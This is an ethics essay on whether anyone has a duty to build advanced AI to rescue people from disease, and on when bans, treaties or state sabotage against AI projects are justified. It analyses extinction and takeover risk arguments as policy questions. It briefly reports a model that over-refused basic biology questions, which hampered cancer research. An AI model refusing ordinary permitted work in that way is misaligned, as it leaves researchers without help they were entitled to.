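The regulator can't use the company's defence, because it decides for everybody and has a duty to protect them. It should publish its estimate of how many lives will be lost because of the ban and how many will be saved, and be ready to change the policy if the estimate was wrong.

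The voter has very little power over the result, but many lives may depend on it. Suppose there is a one in 10 million chance that her vote decides a referendum on the ban, and that the better policy would save 10 million lives. If she chooses correctly, her vote saves one life on average. That is a good reason to study the evidence before she votes, but if she does so honestly and still chooses wrongly, her mistake does not make her a murderer.

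## Whether anyone has a duty of rescue to build AI

No developer has promised Maria the protection its system would give, so a critic who says that refusing to build it wrongs her needs another reason to think she was owed that protection. The most likely reason is the duty to rescue people in serious danger.

### The duty and its conditions

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) gives the standard example of a duty of rescue. If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to pull the child out even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer concluded that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it, however far away the victim is. Under T. M. Scanlon's similar rescue principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if that takes only a slight or even moderate sacrifice.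 Scanlon also counts what a person has given up in earlier rescues, so the demands don't grow without limit.

A duty of rescue requires someone in serious peril, someone who can help, and a sacrifice that isn't too great. *How Much for the Child?* (2012) argues that you ordinarily have a duty to make only a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child dying in front of you.

Stephanie Collins argues in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* that we should count only a rescuer's net loss. If she muddies her shoes saving a drowning child, a gift from the child's parents can make up for it. So a developer that expects its system to earn more than it costs can't use the expense as an excuse for not building it.

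A much more important condition for AI is that the rescue must not endanger other people. Singer's definition rules out a rescue that causes something comparably bad or is wrong in itself. Pummer also defends strong constraints against helping people by harming others, according to the University of St Andrews' *Theron Pummer's book—The Rules of Rescue—is officially out*. In Foot's example, a driver could reach five drowning people by running over one person on the path. She has no duty to reach them that way because she isn't allowed to.

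French law has a similar condition. Under Article 223-6 of the Penal Code, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril can go to prison for up to five years, but only if they could have helped, in person or by calling for help, without risk to themselves or third parties.

A sensible ban on endangering third parties would allow small risks, such as those of ordinary driving. A ban on all risk would excuse almost everyone from the duty of rescue, since even a lifeboat might hit a swimmer. But a 1% chance of killing everyone isn't a small risk.

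### Who is in danger, and how likely AI is to save them

In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris notes that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year and sets out the argument that if AI can cure it, anyone who slows AI down is letting those people die. His guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, replies that the promise of a cure is false.

Unlike the child in the pond, these patients are not in front of the person who might save them, and that difference may matter. David Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that the strict duty comes from a direct encounter, normally between people who are physically close, in which the victim depends on this particular rescuer. He thinks an aid worker hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine must stop to save a drowning child, even if missing the plane means that more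 people die. If that is right, the duty of rescue isn't a duty to save as many lives as possible, and the huge number of people AI might save doesn't create a duty of rescue to build it.

Singer would reject this limit, and it seems to excuse developers too easily. But Miller allows exceptions, such as a drone operator who sees on a remote camera that only he can save someone. A company that had finished a safe cure and knew which patients needed it would be in much the same position, but a company deciding whether to train its next model doesn't know whom it would save, if anyone.

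Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the duty. Collins argues that the chance of success need only be proportionate to the stakes. If a giant asteroid were about to kill everyone this weekend, someone with a rocket might have a duty to fire it even if it would probably miss. But her rocket endangers nobody. If the asteroid would probably miss the Earth anyway, and the rocket had a one in ten chance of knocking it into our path, there would be no duty to fire it and good reason to forbid it. If the aim is humanity's survival, AI looks more like this second rocket on the earlier estimates of background risk.

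How likely AI is to help patients depends on what is holding medicine back. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials will be the main obstacle, and that spending billions on faster pre-clinical research won't remove it. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. Two of the three organisations sell or develop AI, so they had little reason to understate its usefulness.

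Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do human researchers' work.

Both views could be right about different diseases. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, discovering more of them a year later delays nobody's treatment. But some diseases, including some cancers, have no promising drug, and finding one a year later means that patients get it a year later, however long the trials take. A critic who counts every death from disease during a pause as a failed rescue assumes that all diseases are of this second kind and that AI would overcome them at once.

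### Surgery on an unconscious patient

Supporters of a launch have a good reply to Foot's case. The person on the path gains nothing from the driver's journey, whereas most of the people AI endangers could also benefit from it. Doctors will operate on an unconscious accident victim, even if the operation might kill her, because she would probably die without it and would presumably agree if she could. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery appeals for a similar reason, since the people at risk are the patients themselves.

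The argument for a duty of rescue is strongest if the choice is between launching AI now and never launching it, because almost everyone alive will otherwise die of something AI might have prevented. But most supporters of a pause want only to delay the launch. Launching a year earlier saves only the people who would have died in that year, who are fewer than one in a hundred of the people the launch endangers.

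Nobody knows in advance exactly who those people are, so everyone has some chance of being among them, but the chances are very unequal. By Bostrom's formula, a launch at a 20% risk can be a good bet for an old man and a bad one for a young woman. The launch would expose both of them to the risk, even though she would be better off waiting.

The man's claim isn't weaker just because he is old. Bostrom rejects the view that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it, which would favour the woman and a later launch. His reason is that extra years now often bring illness and loneliness that AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. So the man has a strong claim to help, but it is much less clear that he can claim help that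 endangers the woman without her agreement.

The comparison with emergency surgery also fails because people can be asked about AI. Surgeons may presume consent only when the patient can't answer and can't safely wait. If she is awake and refuses, they have to stop, even if the operation would save her life. People can say what they think about AI, and some have already objected to it. No single objector or enthusiast can decide for everyone, so some public decision seems necessary. But a developer that hasn't asked people can't claim that they would have agreed.

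Surgeons also usually know the odds from many earlier operations, and an independent colleague can check their advice. AI developers have no earlier cases from which to learn the odds, and those who recommend building AI may stand to make a fortune from it.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants slower AI progress even though she could benefit greatly from a cure for cancer. She explained why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. At 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who also carries it, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is now 35, and one in four carriers gets breast cancer by 40. Surgeons recently removed her ovaries.

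Dario Amodei, who mentored Pierson early in her career, has since predicted that powerful AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95%. Pierson doesn't expect a cure soon. An AI system can generate as much chess data as it needs by playing against itself, but data about cancer come from experiments and trials that take time, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. She adds that researchers have yet to make full use of existing tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

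She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she would cheer for more powerful systems if curing cancer were all they did. But she objects that they will affect much else, and that people are moving too fast to make sure the effects are good. Her example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The company initially blocked most basic biology questions because it feared the model might help people make bioweapons. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models, so the danger to third parties directly reduced the chance of a rescue.

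Pierson is giving up less than the essay's title suggests, because she doubts that faster progress would save her. Her preference for waiting would be more striking if she expected a cure next year. She can also give up only her own claim to rescue, and a patient with six months to live might choose differently. But her essay is a good reason not to assume that everyone at high risk of cancer wants AI as soon as possible.

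### Who would hold the duty

If there were a duty to build AI, it wouldn't obviously fall on any particular developer. Singer denies that your duty to save a drowning child shrinks because other people nearby are doing nothing. But he accepts that what they have done or will do matters, since nobody has to give more than the victims still need. So if one developer is about to launch a system, nobody needs an equally good one from another.

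Miller thinks that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty first belongs to all of them together. They have to divide the work fairly, for example by drawing straws to decide who swims out. If one of them, Alice, tries to organise the others and they ignore her, he thinks she has a strong moral reason to carry out the rescue herself, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but not a strict duty of justice.

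On this view, A to E would have to agree on who should build what before any of them had a strict duty to build. Nobody on the beach would mind if Alice swam out without waiting for the straws, because she would endanger only herself. A developer that appoints itself to rescue humanity puts everyone else at risk, so skipping the agreement is much more serious.

An eager rescuer can also get in the way of a better one. In an example from Collins, you would give a drowning toddler a concussion while pulling him out, but someone else would save him unhurt. If you rush in first, the toddler loses the better rescue. She concludes that the person best placed to help has a stronger duty to do so than others who could help. Similarly, if developer B's AI system would arrive a few months after developer A's but be much safer, A's launch would deprive everyone of the better rescue.

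Miller thinks bystanders may use reasonable force to make someone carry out a rescue. If you can't swim, for example, you may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in to save someone. Anyone who claims that refusing to build AI breaches a strict duty of rescue should therefore be willing to let a government force an unwilling company to build it.

A government more plausibly has the duty than a company does, since it already owes its people protection and they can vote it out. But launching AI would also endanger foreigners, who never gave that government the authority to do so. Humanity as a whole would have the authority, but it has no procedure for deciding. If Miller's account applies to humanity as a whole, humanity's first duty is to create such a procedure.

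Some developers seem to want others to take part in the decision. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. These appeals are hard to reconcile with the idea that each company has its own duty to keep building AI.

### Safer ways to rescue people

A duty to protect people from asteroids, pandemics and disease requires building advanced AI only if nothing safer would work. Similarly, someone who can save a drowning man by throwing him a rope shouldn't drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach him.

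For asteroids, safer methods already exist. By current estimates, astronomers have found more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, the ones most likely to cause a global disaster. They have found fewer than half of those over 140 metres, which could destroy a large city. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. More telescopes and a few spacecraft ready to launch would remove much of the remaining danger without superintelligence.

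Preparing for pandemics is harder, but a lack of intelligence wasn't one of the main obstacles in 2020 either. An automated system run by the Canadian company BlueDot flagged the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but most governments still responded too late. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but many poor countries waited much longer for supplies. Governments could build spare vaccine factories, stockpile good masks and improve ventilation now. These measures might not stop a virus designed to defeat them. Advanced AI might stop such a virus, though it might also help someone design one.

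In medicine, specialised AI has produced real but limited results. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) cites a study that counted 950 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, 723 of them for radiology. Authorisation doesn't show how many lives a device has saved. Stronger evidence came in August 2026, when Moderna and Merck announced that a personalised cancer vaccine, designed partly by machine learning, had met its main goal in a phase 3 melanoma trial. The vaccine isn't a general cure for cancer, but the result didn't depend on superintelligence.

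Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, wants to turn AI away from improving itself and towards curing cancer. The two may be hard to separate. DeepTech also describes an Anthropic experiment that month in which Claude, a general-purpose model, operated a set of specialised models and designed new proteins that could bind to several targets. Better general models might therefore make specialised ones more useful. But Claude did this without being superintelligent, so a government could encourage such work while holding back the next, more dangerous systems.

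Safer tools won't save everyone. They may not stop ageing, and if developers wait, some patients will die of cancers that only a far more capable system could have cured in time. Those patients' need can't give a company a duty to endanger billions of other people who haven't agreed to the risk, but it can oblige the company to do what it safely can, much as French law may still require someone who can't safely rescue a drowning man to call for help. A developer that holds back its most powerful system still has skilled researchers and many chips, and the danger of superintelligence doesn't excuse it from using them to work on vaccines.

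## Whether stopping others by force or law is itself imposing a risk

A man is drowning, and two people stand on the bank. One has a rope but fails to throw it. The other prevents a stranger from throwing a rope by holding her arm until the man goes under.

If advanced AI would save lives, a developer that declines to build it is like a bystander who doesn't throw a rope to drowning people, and a government that stops others from building it is like a bystander who stops someone else from throwing one. The developer can say it only left people in the danger they already faced, but the government can't. If the rope was really a live electric cable, though, the second bystander may have saved everyone in the water. People who want to stop AI don't know whether it would save people or kill them.

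### Holding back a rescuer

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished two ways of allowing something to happen. You can leave events alone, as when you let a tap keep leaking, or remove something that was holding them back, as when you pull a plug and the water drains away. On this account, someone who snatches a rope away from a drowning man only allows him to drown, because the water kills him.

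That seems too lenient. Foot distinguishes a right to help from a right against interference, which is usually stronger, and this distinction explains part of what the second bystander did wrong. While the first bystander withheld help, the second interfered with a stranger who was using her own rope, and the drowning man died as a result.

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looks at cases in which somebody removes a protection. In one, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net to catch him. McMahan says that the man's enemy kills him if he takes the net away, but that the firefighter only allows him to die if he moves the net to catch two other people.

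The enemy is malicious and the firefighter isn't, so their motives might explain the difference between the cases. Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives an example in which the motive stays the same. A private citizen moves a net away from a falling man because he needs it to save his wife from another fire. Woollard thinks he merely allows the man to die, and may do so, if the net is his own, but does harm and acts wrongly if it belongs to the falling man.

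Ownership matters in a similar way when someone blocks AI. A chip supplier that decides not to sell to a developer is like someone who keeps his own net, whereas a government that seizes the developer's chips, or forbids a willing supplier to sell them, is like someone who takes away another person's net. The AI system isn't protecting anyone yet, but on McMahan's account that excuses only a person who was providing the protection himself.

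Others think preventing a rescue is neither killing nor letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Hanser holds that it is no worse than letting someone die, other things being equal, but that it is worse if the victim needed something that didn't belong to the person who prevented the rescue. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

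A new AI system would lower Maria's yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.8%. If A refuses to build it, Maria loses only help that A would have given her. If A stops B from building it, she loses help that she would have had without A. According to Kamm, this kind of loss is one of the things that can make killing worse than letting die. In this sense, A imposes 0.2 percentage points of risk on Maria by blocking B, but not by refusing to build the system.

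A could reply that B's system also had a 0.1% chance of killing Maria, and that B had no right to expose her to that risk without her agreement. That is a good reason for the public to decide whether B may launch, but a weaker one for A to decide, since Maria hasn't authorised A either.

### When stopping someone counts as defence

Suppose a man is drowning among a hundred swimmers, and the stranger's cable has a 10% chance of being live, in which case it would kill all 101 of them. Throwing it would lead to about ten deaths on average, while holding the stranger back would lead to one. The bystander should hold her back, even though he will probably be preventing a rescue. If he could test the cable in a few seconds, he should do that first.

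Most legal systems and most philosophers allow force in defence of others under similar conditions. The threat must be likely enough, the force must be the mildest means of removing it, and the harm done must be proportionate to the harm prevented. The target of serious force must also be liable to it, meaning that he has lost the right to complain because of what he has done.

A threat doesn't have to be probable to justify a response. If a man aims a gun at you and there's a 10% chance it's loaded, you may defend yourself without waiting to find out. But the traditional rule for states is stricter. In 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

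AI might give no such clear warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments have to stop development well before that point. This is reasonable, but it gives up the protection that Webster's rule offers against mistakes. An army crossing the border leaves little doubt about the threat, whereas a government that acts against an AI project years before it finishes is relying on a forecast.

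**Intervention must be necessary.** A ban on B's project is unnecessary if B would accept outside tests and abide by the results, and sabotage is unnecessary if a ban would work. Force must also be able to remove the threat, because stopping B does little for anyone's safety if C launches an equally dangerous system the next month.

**Proportionality.** Suppose a five-year delay would halve the 10% risk of extinction from B's system, raising humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 94.5% after accounting for background risk. If an attack on B's project has a 50% chance of causing that delay and otherwise changes nothing, it raises the chance of survival to 92.3% on average.

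Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would approve of the attack even if it had a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, provided that the survivors could rebuild. But that risk of war amounts to 200 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 180 million that the lower extinction risk would prevent among people now alive. A supporter of the attack could also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Even a tiny estimated fall in extinction risk would then justify almost any war, and the estimate would come from the government that wanted to attack.

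Foot might object to attacking a data centre even if it would lead to fewer deaths. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she says that we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people would drown, but not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. A war that began with such an attack would be a new threat, like the flood started to stop the fire. Foot also thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them, though she considered both very strict.

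**Liability.** McMahan elsewhere describes a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks she is liable to defensive force because she chose to drive, knowing that driving is slightly dangerous. Other philosophers disagree, because she did nothing wrong. A company that knowingly takes a 10% risk with everyone's lives is much more responsible than this driver, so it has little ground for complaint if a regulator makes it stop. It doesn't follow that its engineers are liable to violence, particularly those who sincerely believe the system is safe. The cleaners at its data centre and the families who live nearby have done nothing to endanger anyone.

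These conditions rule out private violence against AI companies. An attack on one company's staff would leave its rivals free to continue, and people who fear AI can still go to court, lobby and vote.

### Who has to prove what

Developers tend to say that anyone who wants to stop them must first prove that they are dangerous, as a prosecutor must prove a crime. Their opponents would apply the rule we use for new drugs, which requires anyone who wants to expose the public to a danger to prove first that it is safe. Both are good rules, and launching advanced AI falls under both because it is a company's own business and also a danger to strangers. Each side can therefore sincerely believe that the other has the burden of proof.

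The burden of justifying a ban could usefully depend on how long the ban lasts. A year's delay would result in at most about 62 million deaths, roughly the expected number from a launch with a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. So if a year of tests would reliably show whether the system was dangerous, a risk above 0.8% would be enough to justify a one-year ban, even for someone who counted only people now alive. For a permanent ban, Bostrom's break-even risk for people now alive is 97%.

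A government could ban an AI system for a year on fairly weak evidence of danger and require stronger evidence each time it renewed the ban. Criminal law also requires stronger evidence for longer detention. The police can hold a suspect briefly on reasonable suspicion, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to imprison him for years.

American proposals from late 2026 place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This standard is close to Webster's rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so if nobody could tell whether a model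 was safe, the developer would probably have to wait.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares Schiff's bill with two others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

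Other opponents of AI development have gone to court, where they have to prove their case. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are awkward for the companies, but a judge may still doubt that these laws give a court the power to stop a whole technology.

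### What laws and export controls add to the risk

A law or court order can delay a cure, just as sabotage can. But the developer can appeal, officials have to give reasons, and a judge or legislature can correct a mistake without anyone having been attacked. American courts deciding whether to grant a temporary order generally consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win and how much each side would suffer in the meantime, which is similar to the conditions for defensive force.

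A national law adds danger mainly because foreign rivals may catch up if it slows the leader near the end, as the monthly risk ceiling did in Gan's scenario. They would be less likely to catch up if the same delay were spread over the whole period. An American court order has a similar weakness, because it wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

Export controls act on the follower instead. By Gan's formula, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader would need about 16 if controls halved the progress it makes through its own research. Halving what it learns from the leader would have almost the same effect. The four extra months make the world safer only if the leader uses them to work on safety rather than to get further ahead.

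Chip controls also affect people who have nothing to do with the race. A hospital or university in the follower's country may lose access to the same chips as the country's most reckless AI developer. Exempting such buyers would make the controls fairer but would also give smugglers a way around them.

### An agreement enforced on everyone

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement for a worldwide halt that the United States and China would lead and that would last as long as necessary, possibly decades.

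The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs of more than 10^22 would need approval. Anyone with hardware more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI services, and researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes such as diagnosing disease, so the agreement would block only some possible rescues.

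The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea but unavoidable here. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. A ban that did not restrict research would soon have to cover ordinary people's computers. The draft avoids this by monitoring researchers through interviews, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

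Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways. The draft commits members to a process for settling disputes, so that they take such measures less often.

Under Article II, members would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so they would not have to prove what a secretive government intends. The assumption seems fair as grounds for an inspection or a fine, much as a speed limit applies to drivers who mean no harm. But it is a poor basis for an attack, because it would apply equally to a group of hospitals that broke the limit to train a diagnostic model and to a dictator seeking world domination.

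Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, end the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that authoritarian governments could abuse some of its powers, but they expect worse if the race continues, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This answer is fair but incomplete. The council in charge would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Everyone else would live under a halt run by those two governments, so the agreement has as much of a problem with consent as a launch does.

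The draft borrows much of its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built its own. The world has survived these failures. Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single superintelligence, so their agreement has to prevent every one. Enforcing such a treaty is especially dangerous because its members can never accept defeat. If sanctions fail against a country with nuclear weapons, they have to choose between a confrontation and what they believe is extinction.

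### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the capabilities a treaty would forbid and, without ways to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect states to rely on threats instead. Any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers.

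If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that delays superintelligence and pushes states towards inspections, since a government that lets inspectors in has less reason to fear sabotage. They don't want the stalemate to last for decades. To keep it from leading to war, they recommend that states make clear in advance which projects they would respond to and how, spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers, and build the largest ones far from cities. They regard physical attacks as a late resort and probably unnecessary.

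Hendrycks and colleagues give a state two reasons to disable a rival's AI project: the rival might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and become too powerful. The second reason is a serious flaw in the case for sabotage as a defence of humanity, because it applies even to a perfectly safe system that would cure diseases all over the world. A state that sabotaged such a system would be like a bystander who withholds a rope from a rescuer because he doesn't want her to become popular. He might have a better excuse if she had said that she would rule the town afterwards, and some governments do have grounds for that kind of fear.

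*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides down but warns that it risks military escalation. It adds that the balance may not last. If AI projects become very hard to sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile attack, and deterrence becomes dangerously unstable just as AI is becoming most capable.

Another weakness is that a state with poor information may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. The paper's precedents include American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, which produced a bomb anyway, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. Historians now think that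 Germany was nowhere near a bomb, though the saboteurs couldn't have known that.

### What the strike on Osirak did

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, because Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

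Defenders of the strike say that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a nuclear bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force for making the Gulf War easier, although the United States had voted to condemn the strike ten years earlier.

Critics say that the attack made Iraq more determined. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme. It concluded that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower, harder technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, though some of his other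 claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable. The programme ended only with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

The two sides disagree about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to produce plutonium secretly, but Iraq could have expelled them, and no record can settle whether it would have. Attacks on reactors do not always backfire. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

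An attack on an AI project seems more likely to turn out as the raid on Osirak did. Iraq lost a building but kept its scientists. An AI developer would keep its scientists and its algorithms, and could perhaps move its work to smaller, hidden sites. The country under attack would also have a new reason to want powerful AI. But advanced chips are hard to replace in large numbers, so an attack might gain more time than the raid on Osirak did. In either case, a government could not learn from the result whether the project had been dangerous.

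### The most alarmed state decides

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project if *any* rival finds the risk unacceptable. They present this as a source of stability, but it also lets the government least willing to accept the risk decide for all the others.

Suppose A is building a system that the governments of B, C, D and E can each disable. If each trusts its own estimate, the veto model implies a 49.9% chance that at least one of them attacks a good project (V = +1). Unlike a mistaken veto, a mistaken attack might also start a war.

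If each government attacked only when its estimate was below −1, as four veto-holders should, the chance of stopping a good project would fall to 8.8%, and the chance of stopping a bad one (V = −1) would still be 94%. Keeping the threshold at zero but requiring a second government to agree before anyone attacked would work about as well, with chances of 12% for the good project and 99% for the bad one. Neither rule would restrain a government that knew a project was good for the world but attacked it because it was bad for that government.

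A government that can act alone may not ask others for their opinion first, especially if it fears that asking would reveal its plans. Israel did not tell the United States, its closest ally, before it bombed Osirak.
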